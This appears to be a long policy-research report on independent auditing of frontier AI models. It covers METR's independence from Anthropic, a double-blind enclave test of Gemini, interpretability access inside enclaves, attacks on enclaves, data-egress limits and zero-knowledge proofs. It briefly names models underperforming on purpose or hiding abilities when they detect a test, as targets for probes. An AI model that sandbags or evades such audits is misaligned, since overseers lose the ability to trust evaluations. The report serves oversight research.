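Staff may only use public information when commenting on developers. They should also avoid sweeping comparisons, such as "no company has anything close to this ability", because a listener could guess that they had seen the unreleased models. These rules prevent leaks, but they keep some well-informed people out of public debate.

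METR's measures work best against carelessness. Background checks and small project teams reduce but cannot remove the risk that someone will deliberately leak a secret. Outside attackers are a separate danger. METR (2026) reported that in May 2026 attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed to the internet by mistake. When auditors use Anthropic's equipment, METR needs to keep fewer confidential files on its own systems, but Anthropic may be able to see more of what the auditors are doing.

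#### Moving to a new employer

An auditor who moves to another developer takes what they remember with them, and one who hopes to work for the company under examination may hesitate to criticise it. Bot Mutiny reports that this conflict of interest came up during the assessment, because one member of METR's team had been discussing a role with Anthropic. That person received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the same conflict review the person's work.

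The review protects the findings but does not restrict auditors' later employment. METR's public description of its confidentiality measures does not mention a waiting period before its staff may join an AI developer. Under Anthropic's published requirements for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A waiting period would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, and some of what the auditor knew would be out of date by the time it ended. It could also make recruiting harder for METR, because people with the right skills are likely to want to work for developers at some point.

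### Dependence on the host

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. The article appeared in September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators continuing access and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, whose authority, unlike METR's, is backed by law.

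Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. But the people who understand this research well enough to assess it form a small community, and an evaluator with no such ties might not know what to ask.

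Anthropic has little financial influence over METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's need for access to companies is a greater risk to its independence. It said in the assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect that access in future.

METR's review of the August risk report is better evidence of its independence than the assessment's headline result. Shortly before a planned sale of shares, METR told readers that Anthropic's public wording had been less informative than it could have been, and that the company might have crossed its own threshold months earlier. Anthropic had little reason to suppress the assessment's headline result. Amodei had already argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and faster progress may appeal to potential investors even though it is a warning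 to regulators.

Letting others see the evidence METR saw would reduce the need to rely on its judgement. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should demand the full report. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more organisations. If it gave one of them the redacted evidence, that evaluator could say whether it agreed with METR without revealing what was redacted. A second independent opinion would help, though Anthropic would still have chosen both evaluators.

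## A double-blind test of a Gemini model in a hardware enclave

An auditor who works through an interface or on company equipment usually has to trust the developer not to look at the tests. Running the model somewhere else could keep the tests secret, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) called protecting both sides' secrets at once "mutual privacy".

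On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside bodies had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the weights, and without Google seeing their questions. The testers were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit organisation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They used an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) is the participants' joint technical account of the test. Half of its thirty authors work at Google.

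### How an enclave protects data

Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network. But a processor has to decrypt the data before working on it, so whoever runs the computer can then read it from memory.

An enclave keeps the data encrypted in memory too. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key that only the hardware can read. The chip uses the key to encrypt everything the enclave puts in memory, then destroys it when the enclave stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even the core of the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and that debugging tools for watching a running program do not work inside the enclave.

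Encryption is no help if the program inside the enclave copies the data out. Before sending anything secret, an outsider therefore needs to know which program is running:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it. These fingerprints, called measurements, cover everything from the start-up code to the final application.
2. The chip signs a report containing the measurements. It uses a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. The signed report is the attestation.
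3. The outsider compares the measurements with those of the software they expect. If every one matches, they release the data, or the key that decrypts it, to the enclave.

The attestation also includes a public key that the enclave made when it started. Only that enclave can decrypt messages encrypted with this key, so the operator cannot divert the data to another machine. To stop the operator from replaying an old attestation, the outsider sends a random number and checks that it appears in the new one.

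Large models run on GPUs, specialised chips separate from the main processor, so both chips need protection. In its protected mode, NVIDIA's H100 GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it only in its own private memory, and encrypts the results before sending them back.

To know which program a measurement belongs to, someone has to rebuild that program from its source code and get the same measurement. The reviewers of Huawei's equipment could rarely do this.

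### When both sides have secret code

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who do not trust the owner of a rented computer. In a double-blind test, two customers share the enclave and do not trust each other either. Trask and colleagues explain the basic solution with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their fortunes. The millionaires agree on a public program that reads two numbers, outputs which person is richer and deletes everything. Each checks the attestation to confirm that the enclave is running this program, then sends in the size of their fortune.

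A commercial model is harder to test this way because the programs are secret too. The code that runs the model reveals its architecture, and the auditor's code may reveal what the auditor is looking for. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of the code it submits. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. No function on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden parts can't leak the test questions, and an auditor can approve the code without reading all of it.

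This check only prevents leaks. Code made entirely of permitted arithmetic could still handle the auditor's questions differently from those of ordinary users.

### Earlier trials

The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, the open-source software that handled the exchange of code and approvals in the Gemini pilot. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used PySyft for a first trial. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had a real secret at stake. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows from a public biology dataset. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds on Microsoft's cloud, according to MINT Research's news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

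A group at the University of Cambridge wanted enclaves to produce results that the public could verify as well. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed a protocol with three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, the developer shrinks it inside an enclave by storing each weight less precisely. The enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the original and the smaller version.
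2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log. It links the result to the fingerprints of the model, program and questions.
3. **Use.** When the developer offers the model to users, another enclave loads it and stops if its fingerprint does not match the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its result.

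Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. Amazon's enclaves did not support GPUs, so the model ran on CPUs.

| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
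| No enclave, four cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, GPU | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. Each token also costs about 48 times as much in the enclave. Running without a GPU raises the cost about 22-fold, and the enclave roughly doubles it again, mainly because it needs a larger machine. With the same number of cores, the model runs only 10% slower inside the enclave than outside it.

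Schnabl and colleagues predicted that an enclave with a suitable GPU might cost as little as five times ordinary GPU use. Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing for AI, puts the usual overhead of NVIDIA's protected GPU mode much lower, at about 5–7%.

### The Gemini pilot

The Gemini pilot was the first of these trials in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026), the first version of AILuminate has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps more in reserve. AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

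Without an enclave, such prompts could end up in a developer's training data by accident, even if the developer had promised not to keep records of them.

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor gathers the prompts and any code for the test.
2. One side starts the enclave. This side can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.
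3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to work together closely, the two sides can exchange dummy versions of the model and test for practice.
5. Each side sends its code and secret files to the enclave in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side the two have agreed on.

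The pilot's enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Singapore's institute then ran a separate test, with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The participants published their method but not their results. Trask and colleagues do not report the number of prompts, the running time, the cost or any score. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses money from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

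The pilot therefore shows that a double-blind test is possible, but not how safe the model is. It also doesn't provide a budget that other auditors could use. Trask and colleagues cite NVIDIA's figure of under 5% for the computing overhead. They found that the main obstacle was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, but did not report how many hours this took.

The model was also well known and small. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, so the public had been using the model for about a year. The model fitted on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. One with a trillion two-byte weights would need at least 25 such GPUs. Trask and colleagues plan to move to clusters of protected machines. Tinfoil reports that a model with about 744 billion weights has already run in protected mode on eight newer GPUs, in an experiment on reading activations.

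#### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses, and each left AVERI relying more on Google.

The hidden code was supposed to use only functions from the agreed list. But parts of Gemini depend on Google's own software, and rewriting them with open-source functions would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only permitted functions. Google told AVERI this beforehand, and AVERI accepted it.

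Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because each build includes private signing keys that only Google has. The source code is public, and an outside party has validated the build process. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not check that this version came from the public code alone.

In the pilot, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to trust a Google service to confirm that Google could not see the prompts. In the full design, each participant checks the chip maker's signature independently.

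These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to prevent accidental leaks. The enclave made it much harder for prompts to end up in an ordinary log and later in training data, and Google had little reason to mount an elaborate attack on a test of an old model. If a regulator used the same set-up to decide whether Google could keep using a new model, Google would have far more reason to look at the questions.

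### Who could still see the prompts

Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to work together to break an enclave's protection. France's cybersecurity agency is less confident. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of attacker. In the Gemini pilot they would have been the following:

| Attacker | In the Gemini pilot | Protection from an enclave |
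|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Another user of Google Cloud | Useful extra protection on top of the usual separation between customers |
| An administrator | A dishonest Google employee | Makes attacks harder, but cannot be relied on against a targeted, active attack |
| Someone with physical access to the machine | Google itself | Outside the chip makers' guarantees |
| The manufacturer or its suppliers | Intel, NVIDIA or a company that supplies them | None, because the design assumes they are honest |

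By this account, Google would not have needed help from Intel or NVIDIA to attack the enclave, because it had the machine in its possession. ANSSI advises customers who fear targeted attacks by a cloud company to choose another company they trust, or to use their own hardware and guard it physically. It still considers enclaves a worthwhile extra layer of defence.

ANSSI also found that no enclave system of this kind had passed a security evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard. Cloud companies often add their own software to the part of the system the customer is supposed to control, and an attestation may not cover all of that software.

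AVERI took a greater risk than Google in the pilot. Its prompts were on a machine that belonged to Google, the company it was testing. Google's weights never left Google's cloud, so even a complete failure of the enclave would not have given them to AVERI. Using a neutral company's cloud could make this fairer, and the 2024 trial used Microsoft's, but the developer would have to send its weights to another company, possibly a competitor. A neutral cloud also doesn't remove the need to trust the chip maker. In the Cambridge prototype, Amazon both operated the cloud and made the enclave technology.

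### Physical attacks on enclaves

Researchers have shown that people with access to a machine can break an enclave's guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues mention a weakness called memory aliasing, which another group described in a 2025 paper. Each memory module has a chip that reports the module's size. An attacker who rewrites this chip can make the processor use two addresses for the same storage location, then reach the enclave's data through the address that the processor does not protect. On AMD's processors, this allowed attackers to falsify attestations. AMD responded with a firmware update.

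A later attack, TEE.fail, was more serious for arrangements like Google's. In October 2025, academic researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processor always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could work out secret keys from the patterns. These included keys for signing attestations with Intel's TDX, the enclave technology that the Gemini pilot later used. The attack required physical access to the machine and control of its software, but the parts cost less than $1,000.

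Stealing a signing key does more damage than reading one enclave's memory. An attacker with the key from a single genuine chip could sign a false attestation that an ordinary computer was an enclave. The auditor would find the signature valid and send the prompts to a machine that the attacker could read.

Chip makers generally reply that they do not promise their products will resist physical attacks. This is a large gap in an audit, though it may be a reasonable limit for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and worries mostly about hackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND recommends guarding the weights of the most dangerous models with enclaves that are protected against physical attacks.

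A firmware update helps only if the auditor requires it. The attestation includes the firmware's version, so an auditor can refuse to send anything to a machine whose firmware has known weaknesses. Updates don't protect against a weakness that only the attacker knows about.

#### When the developer owns the machines

A remote hacker has to break into the network, avoid detection and usually work without physical access to the hardware. Even a hacker who gains administrator access finds the enclave's memory encrypted.

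A developer that owns the machines has none of these difficulties. It can open a server, attach equipment and practise for months on an identical server, and it decides which machine the auditor will use. The security staff who would normally catch an intruder work for the developer, which in this case is the attacker.

The auditor can make such an attack harder by inspecting and sealing certain machines, then accepting attestations only from their chips. This is possible because each attestation includes a number that identifies the individual chip. The auditor would have to be sure that nobody had already taken the chips' signing keys. A developer that cheated would also need the employees involved to stay silent, and could face penalties if one of them reported it.

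### Which model the attestation identifies

Even when nobody attacks the enclave, an attestation is evidence about only one machine at one time. It identifies the software that the machine loaded at startup. The machine usually loads the weights later from a separate file, so the attestation identifies them only if that software also computes their fingerprint and includes it in a signed statement.

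Trask and colleagues describe how the Gemini pilot measured the software, but not how AVERI could check that Google had loaded the same weights it offered to customers. In principle, a developer could load a safer version for the test. AVERI could have looked for this by asking both the enclave model and the public version of Gemini some non-secret questions and comparing the answers. This check isn't possible for an unreleased model, because there is no public version to compare it with.

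With the fingerprint in the signed statement, an auditor can say that a particular file produced a particular result, but that file may not be the model that the developer's staff use. To show that it is, the developer would also need attestations from the computers that run models for staff, and the fingerprints would have to match. This is the third stage of the Cambridge protocol, with employees as the users.

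Such a system would be a large project, but companies are already building AI services on this technology. Google Cloud (2026) announced in June that it had worked with Apple to run Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's customers, on Google's protected machines. That setup is meant to keep customers' data private, whereas an overseer would want similar machines to report which model they were running.

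Internal models also change often, and the fingerprints would stop matching after any further training. The preparation stage of the Cambridge protocol partly solves this, because an enclave can sign a statement that one file came from another by a known process. Schnabl and colleagues suggest this could cover fine-tuning as well as shrinking.

A record of where a model came from does not show that it still behaves like the original. In the Cambridge experiments, the shrunken Llama model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, while the fuller version on a GPU answered 58.9%. The shrunken model's lower precision was part of the reason. Fine-tuning could make a model differ much more from the version the auditor tested.

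Staff might also use the audited model with different hidden instructions, without its safety filters, or with wider permissions. The attestation would have to cover those settings too, and it still would not show what staff asked the model to do. An overseer needs company records to find that out, and enclaves could also help to check those records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the paper in which AVERI set out its approach, recommends that audits cover internal deployment and the company's decisions about safety, but AVERI's test of Gemini covered neither.

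Suppose a developer shows an overseer 900 servers, and all of them attest that they are running the audited model. The overseer can be fairly confident about those 900 if nobody has tampered with the chips. But if the developer has another 600 servers without enclaves, those produce no attestations, and the overseer would need some other count of the company's machines to discover them.

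## Reading a model's internals inside an enclave

In the Gemini pilot, the auditors received only the model's written answers. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has developed a design that would also let auditors study the calculations behind the answers, still without seeing the weights.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, took up the idea of de facto white-box access and proposed providing it through enclaves, with limits on how much data could leave. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) They left open whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. A later paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, sets out a design with three parts:

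- An enclave holds the developer's model and the auditor's tests.
- A standard interface carries out certain operations on the model, without revealing the weights.
- A controlled exit checks all data before it leaves the enclave.

The design is meant to find problems that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as abilities that a model has but does not show when tested, or dangerous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove. The paper describes three ways to set up the hardware. Each divides trust differently among the participants, so a developer that rejects one might accept another.

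### The permitted operations

Researchers who study open models usually run whatever code they like. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a typical program, which records activations from layer 16 of a small 32-layer Llama model. The program sends a function to the process that holds the model. The function receives the whole model, attaches itself to that layer, and saves the last token's activations to a file. This works only if the researcher turns on a setting whose name includes "allow insecure serialization".

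An auditor who could send such a function to a closed model could change a few lines and save the weights instead. In Pour Demain's design, the auditor asks for an operation and the interface carries it out. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four operations. The uses in this table are examples:

| Operation | What the interface does | Possible use |
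|---|---|---|
| Capturing activations | Copies the activations at chosen layers | Training a probe to detect deliberate underperformance |
| Steering | Changes the activations and lets the model continue | Making the model less aware that it is in a test |
| Input gradients | Calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output | Finding which words caused a refusal |
| Expert routing | Records which parts of the model process each token | Looking for parts that are active mainly on dangerous subjects |

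Expert routing applies only to models that divide some of their layers into many "experts" and use only a few of them to process each token. For example, the cloud company Vultr says that the open model GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses about 40 billion of them for each token.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the version of a model that a developer's staff use still has its safety training. The auditor plans to look for signs of this in the activations. The request might go through the enclave as follows:

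1. The auditor prepares 1,000 prompts, chooses a layer, and writes a short program that turns the activations for each prompt into one score.
2. The developer reviews the program, and the two sides agree on what may leave the enclave. Here, it is 1,000 numbers of four bytes each.
3. Both sides check the enclave's attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted prompts.
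4. The interface checks that the request uses only permitted operations, then runs the model and copies the activations into the enclave's memory.
5. The auditor's program calculates the scores inside the enclave.
6. The exit checks that the result has the agreed form and size, records the release, and sends the auditor a signed copy.

If each set of activations has 8,000 two-byte numbers, the raw activations for this test take up 16 megabytes. The scores take up 4 kilobytes, one four-thousandth as much. The developer therefore reveals far less if the auditor's program computes the scores inside the enclave. But if some scores look strange, the auditor must make another request to examine the activations behind them.

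### The test on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain tested whether this was practical on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. It read the model's internals with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Tinfoil supplied the platform, and McCann-Sayles and Verma published the results on its website. Tinfoil sells this kind of protected computing, so it benefits if the costs look low.

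With vllm-lens attached, the model took 33–38% longer to run inside the enclave than outside it, compared with Tinfoil's 5–7% for ordinary use.

The difference comes mostly from a speed optimisation that vllm-lens has to switch off. A GPU gets its instructions from the computer's main processor, and it needs hundreds of them to produce one token. Software for running models normally uses a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. But vllm-lens uses Python functions called hooks to copy out the activations as each layer runs. Replaying the recording would skip the hooks, so CUDA Graphs has to be off, and the main processor has to send every instruction separately.

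Calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed in an enclave. The delay comes from communication with the main processor, because everything sent between them must be encrypted and pass through a shared staging area. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) measured this delay on NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. Sending one instruction took 7.4 microseconds normally and 26 in an enclave. If a token needs 500 instructions and the GPU has to wait for each one, the enclave adds 9.3 milliseconds per token. If the instructions are recorded in advance and sent as one, it adds less than 0.02 milliseconds.

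McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the effect of the tool from the effect of switching off CUDA Graphs:

| How the model ran | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on, no tool | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The figures reported separately for GLM-5.1 are 6.7% for the first row and 33.4% for the last, so the timings in seconds appear to come from another run. The middle row, with no tool attached, shows that switching off CUDA Graphs causes most of the extra delay.

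These percentages understate how slow the audit is, because each compares two runs with the same settings. An auditor who uses vllm-lens in the enclave waits 2.168 seconds for work that normally takes 0.445 seconds, nearly five times as long. Most of that delay would remain without the enclave, since switching off CUDA Graphs alone more than triples the running time.

Better tools could remove much of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers that the auditor wants to read. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an open-source tool that captures and changes activations while keeping CUDA Graphs on, with a small loss of speed. Its users list the activations they want in a configuration file, which a developer could review more easily than a program. If the tool works equally well in an enclave, reading activations might take little longer than running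 the model alone.

#### Costs on other hardware

The 5–7% figure doesn't apply to every system. Verma and Drean found that on B300 GPUs running software adapted for enclaves, protected mode added about 1% to the time between tokens. With unadapted software, it added about 30% when the system was handling many requests at once and more than 100% when it was handling few, as it might be for an auditor working alone. Phala, which also tested B300s, measured performance losses of 13–25% for text generation.

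A large model has to be spread over several GPUs, which constantly exchange partial results. According to Verma and Drean, NVIDIA's protected mode encrypts these exchanges on the newest chips, but not on the generation that includes the H200. Someone with physical access to a machine that uses the older chips might therefore be able to read activations as they pass between the GPUs.

#### What the test left out

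The GLM-5.1 test resolved the question about size that Tlaie and Farrell had left open. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the developer had no secret weights or architecture to protect. The model also runs on standard public software that vllm-lens can attach hooks to. The developer of a closed model would have to connect the interface to its own software, and might not want the auditor to see how that software works. Trask and colleagues describe hiding a model's architecture as part of the next milestone for their system.

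### How an egress limit works

Even if auditors can use only permitted operations, someone could try to steal the weights by disguising them as results, so the enclave also needs a limit on how much data can leave it.

At one byte (8 bits) per weight, the weights of a model the size of GLM-5.1 fill 744 gigabytes. Suppose that each layer produces 8,000 activations per token, that each activation takes up two bytes, and that the model has 80 layers:

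| What leaves the enclave | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One score for each of 1,000 prompts | 4 kilobytes | Less than a millionth of 1% |
| Activations from one layer for a million tokens | 16 gigabytes | 2.2% |
| Activations from every layer for a million tokens | 1,280 gigabytes | 172% |

Even for a small audit of a million tokens, or 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, a full record of the activations would be larger than the model itself. The auditor therefore has to either choose a few layers or analyse the activations inside the enclave.

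A one-gigabyte limit for the whole audit would let the auditor take out 62,500 sets of activations from a single layer. A thief who used the entire limit to smuggle out weights would get 0.13% of them, and would need 744 such audits to get them all.

#### What a limit can guarantee

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the exit as one that "bounds extraction risk". A basic bound of this kind follows from counting the possible outputs. If *B* bits leave the enclave, there are at most 2^*B* different outputs that the thief could receive. This limits how much the output can help the thief guess a secret:

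chance of guessing correctly afterwards ≤ 2^*B* × chance of guessing correctly before

For example, a thief has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing 40 random bits. After receiving 10 bits of output, the thief's chance is at most 1,024 times better, or about one in 1.1 billion. The weights in the example contain about 5.95 trillion bits, and a one-gigabyte limit allows 8 billion bits of output. If the weights were completely random, the thief would still have to guess about 5.94 trillion bits.

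The calculation assumes that the limit counts every way of sending information out, including the timing of responses and any error messages. The limit also has to cover all audits together, because several auditors could combine what they had taken. Real weights aren't completely random. If a version with half the precision works almost as well, the thief needs only 372 gigabytes, and each released gigabyte is twice as large a share of what the thief needs.

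#### Why counting bytes is not enough

The bound gives almost no protection to short secrets. If a competitor believes that a model's width is one of 16 equally likely values, four bits are enough to identify it. Raw activations also reveal the width, and a record of expert routing can show how many experts the model has and how many of them process each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be highly sensitive.

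The interface could hide the width by compressing every set of activations to the same length, but this might lose some of the detail the auditor needs. Returning only scores would avoid this problem if the auditor already knew what to calculate.

Distillation doesn't require the original weights, so comparing the limit with the 744 gigabytes is a poor way to judge this risk. At about four bytes per token, one gigabyte holds 250 million tokens of text, which could be very useful for training another model. Activations could make the training more efficient because they provide thousands of numbers for the copy to imitate for each token, whereas text provides only the token that the original model produced. Charnock and colleagues also warn that activations and gradients can help an attacker recover some of the weights.

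Checks on data leaving the enclave therefore have to cover the kind of data as well as the amount. For instance, a developer might release scores automatically but have someone review each request for raw activations. The developer could also watch for an auditor who captures activations from ordinary conversations on every subject, since those activations would be more useful for copying the model than for testing it for a particular danger.

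### What auditors would give up

The four permitted operations don't include fine-tuning, even though it has been the most useful addition to black-box access in auditing games so far. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of full white-box access, and include the ability to redefine what the training rewards.

Enclaves can handle some fine-tuning. Verma and Drean trained two open models, with 31 billion and 70 billion weights, on protected GPUs, and training ran 18–32% slower than normal. The slowdown was greater when they trained only a small set of added weights, because the GPUs did less calculation but still needed much of the same communication. Training every weight of a model as large as GLM-5.1 would require several times as much memory as running it, so eight H200s would not be enough.

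An auditor would also find it harder to explore. A researcher with an open model can notice something odd, write code and test an idea within minutes. In the enclave, the auditor might have to wait for the developer to review the code for each new kind of analysis. Code review was one of the main delays in the Gemini pilot. If each review took two days, an auditor with 20 working days could try at most ten new ideas, one after another. The developer could agree to approve a broad range of analyses in advance, which would save time, but it would have to accept more risk.

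The raw activations stay in the enclave, so the auditor cannot reanalyse them later or show them to another expert. Someone who doubted the result could check it only if the developer loaded the same model again.

Auditors would also have to trust that the interface returned the model's real activations, because the developer supplies the code that runs the model. AVERI could not inspect all of the code Google supplied.

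An overseer interested in internal use would get better evidence from this design about what an unreleased model can do and whether it is hiding anything, but not about how staff use it.

### Adoption so far

As of early December 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model has announced that it uses the design. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* described outside access to models' internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on developers' discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, reports that academics broadly agree on the value of deeper access and on the use of secure infrastructure to provide it. But it notes a gap between the systems that are possible and those developers have put in place.

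The Gemini pilot is the closest example, although it gave auditors no access to activations. According to the ICML paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but engineers still have to build and test the interface for auditors. The GLM-5.1 experiment has since tested part of this with an existing tool.

Pour Demain and OpenMined, which provided the software for the Gemini pilot, have begun to combine their work. Tlaie moved from Pour Demain to OpenMined in September. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for a joint event in Brussels on 16 November, included a proposal for a European pilot and a discussion with three European Commission officials. It advertised "5–7% extra inference time" on a model with 744 billion weights, which matches Tinfoil's figure for ordinary use and is much lower than the 33–38% Tinfoil reported with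 vllm-lens attached.

*A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes voluntary pilots first, then mandatory audits once the pilots have shown that the method is feasible. A developer that took part could influence the rules and show that it had nothing to hide. But a successful pilot would bring mandatory audits closer, which gives developers who don't want them a reason not to take part.

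## Cryptographic proofs about a hidden model

Auditors who rely on an enclave have to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either. It is a cryptographic proof that someone did a computation correctly, and it reveals nothing else about the secret numbers involved, which in an AI audit are the weights. A developer could prove that a model it registered in March gave a certain answer, or scored 80% on a certain test, without showing anyone the model. The main drawback is that making a proof takes much longer than running the model.

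### A proof about a model with two weights

The developer first publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the weights and some random numbers. The developer can't later switch to different weights, because nobody can find a second set that matches the commitment. The random numbers stop outsiders from checking guesses about the weights against the code. The developer then writes the model's computation as constraints, equations made of additions and multiplications. The proof shows that the committed weights satisfy those equations for a stated input and output.

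Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 2. It takes two input numbers, multiplies each by the corresponding weight, and adds the results. For the input (2, 1), the only constraint is that twice the first weight plus the second equals the output. The commitment arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the powers of 2 and 3 repeat every 11 steps.

| Step | What the developer does in private | What the verifier sees |
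|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Picks the random numbers 4 and 7, then calculates 2^3 × 3^4 and 2^2 × 3^7 | 4 and 8 |
| Input | Nothing | (2, 1) |
| Output | Calculates 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 | 8 |
| Proof | Combines the random numbers in the same way: 4 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 15, which is equivalent to 4 because the powers repeat every 11 steps | 4 |
| Check | Nothing | 4^2 × 8^1 and 2^8 × 3^4 both leave 13 |

The check works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Raising the two commitments to the powers 2 and 1 repeats the model's calculation in the exponents, where the verifier cannot read the weights. If the developer had claimed an output of 9 with the same proof, the second calculation would have left 3 instead of 13.

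The verifier learns only that twice the first weight plus the second is 8. With a second answer, such as 5 for the input (1, 1), the verifier could work out both weights. A zero-knowledge proof adds nothing to what the outputs reveal, but it doesn't hide the outputs, so it doesn't protect against distillation.

With numbers this small, the developer could cheat by sending 8 as the proof instead of 4, which would make the false output 9 pass. Real systems prevent this by using numbers so large that nobody can find such a value. An output of 19 would also pass, because the powers repeat every 11 steps. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes this second danger in proofs about real models and prevents it by proving that every intermediate value stays within a safe range.

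Real models also multiply secret weights by secret activations, which this simple method cannot handle. So the developer also commits to the intermediate values, and the proof system tests all the equations together at random points. For steps that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

### Proving a test score

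*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole tests. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without further contact with the developer. The developer runs the test, then makes one proof for each answer. Every proof includes the same fingerprint of the weights, so anyone can confirm that one model gave all the answers and then calculate its score. For a small model that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the full test took less than 100 megabytes.

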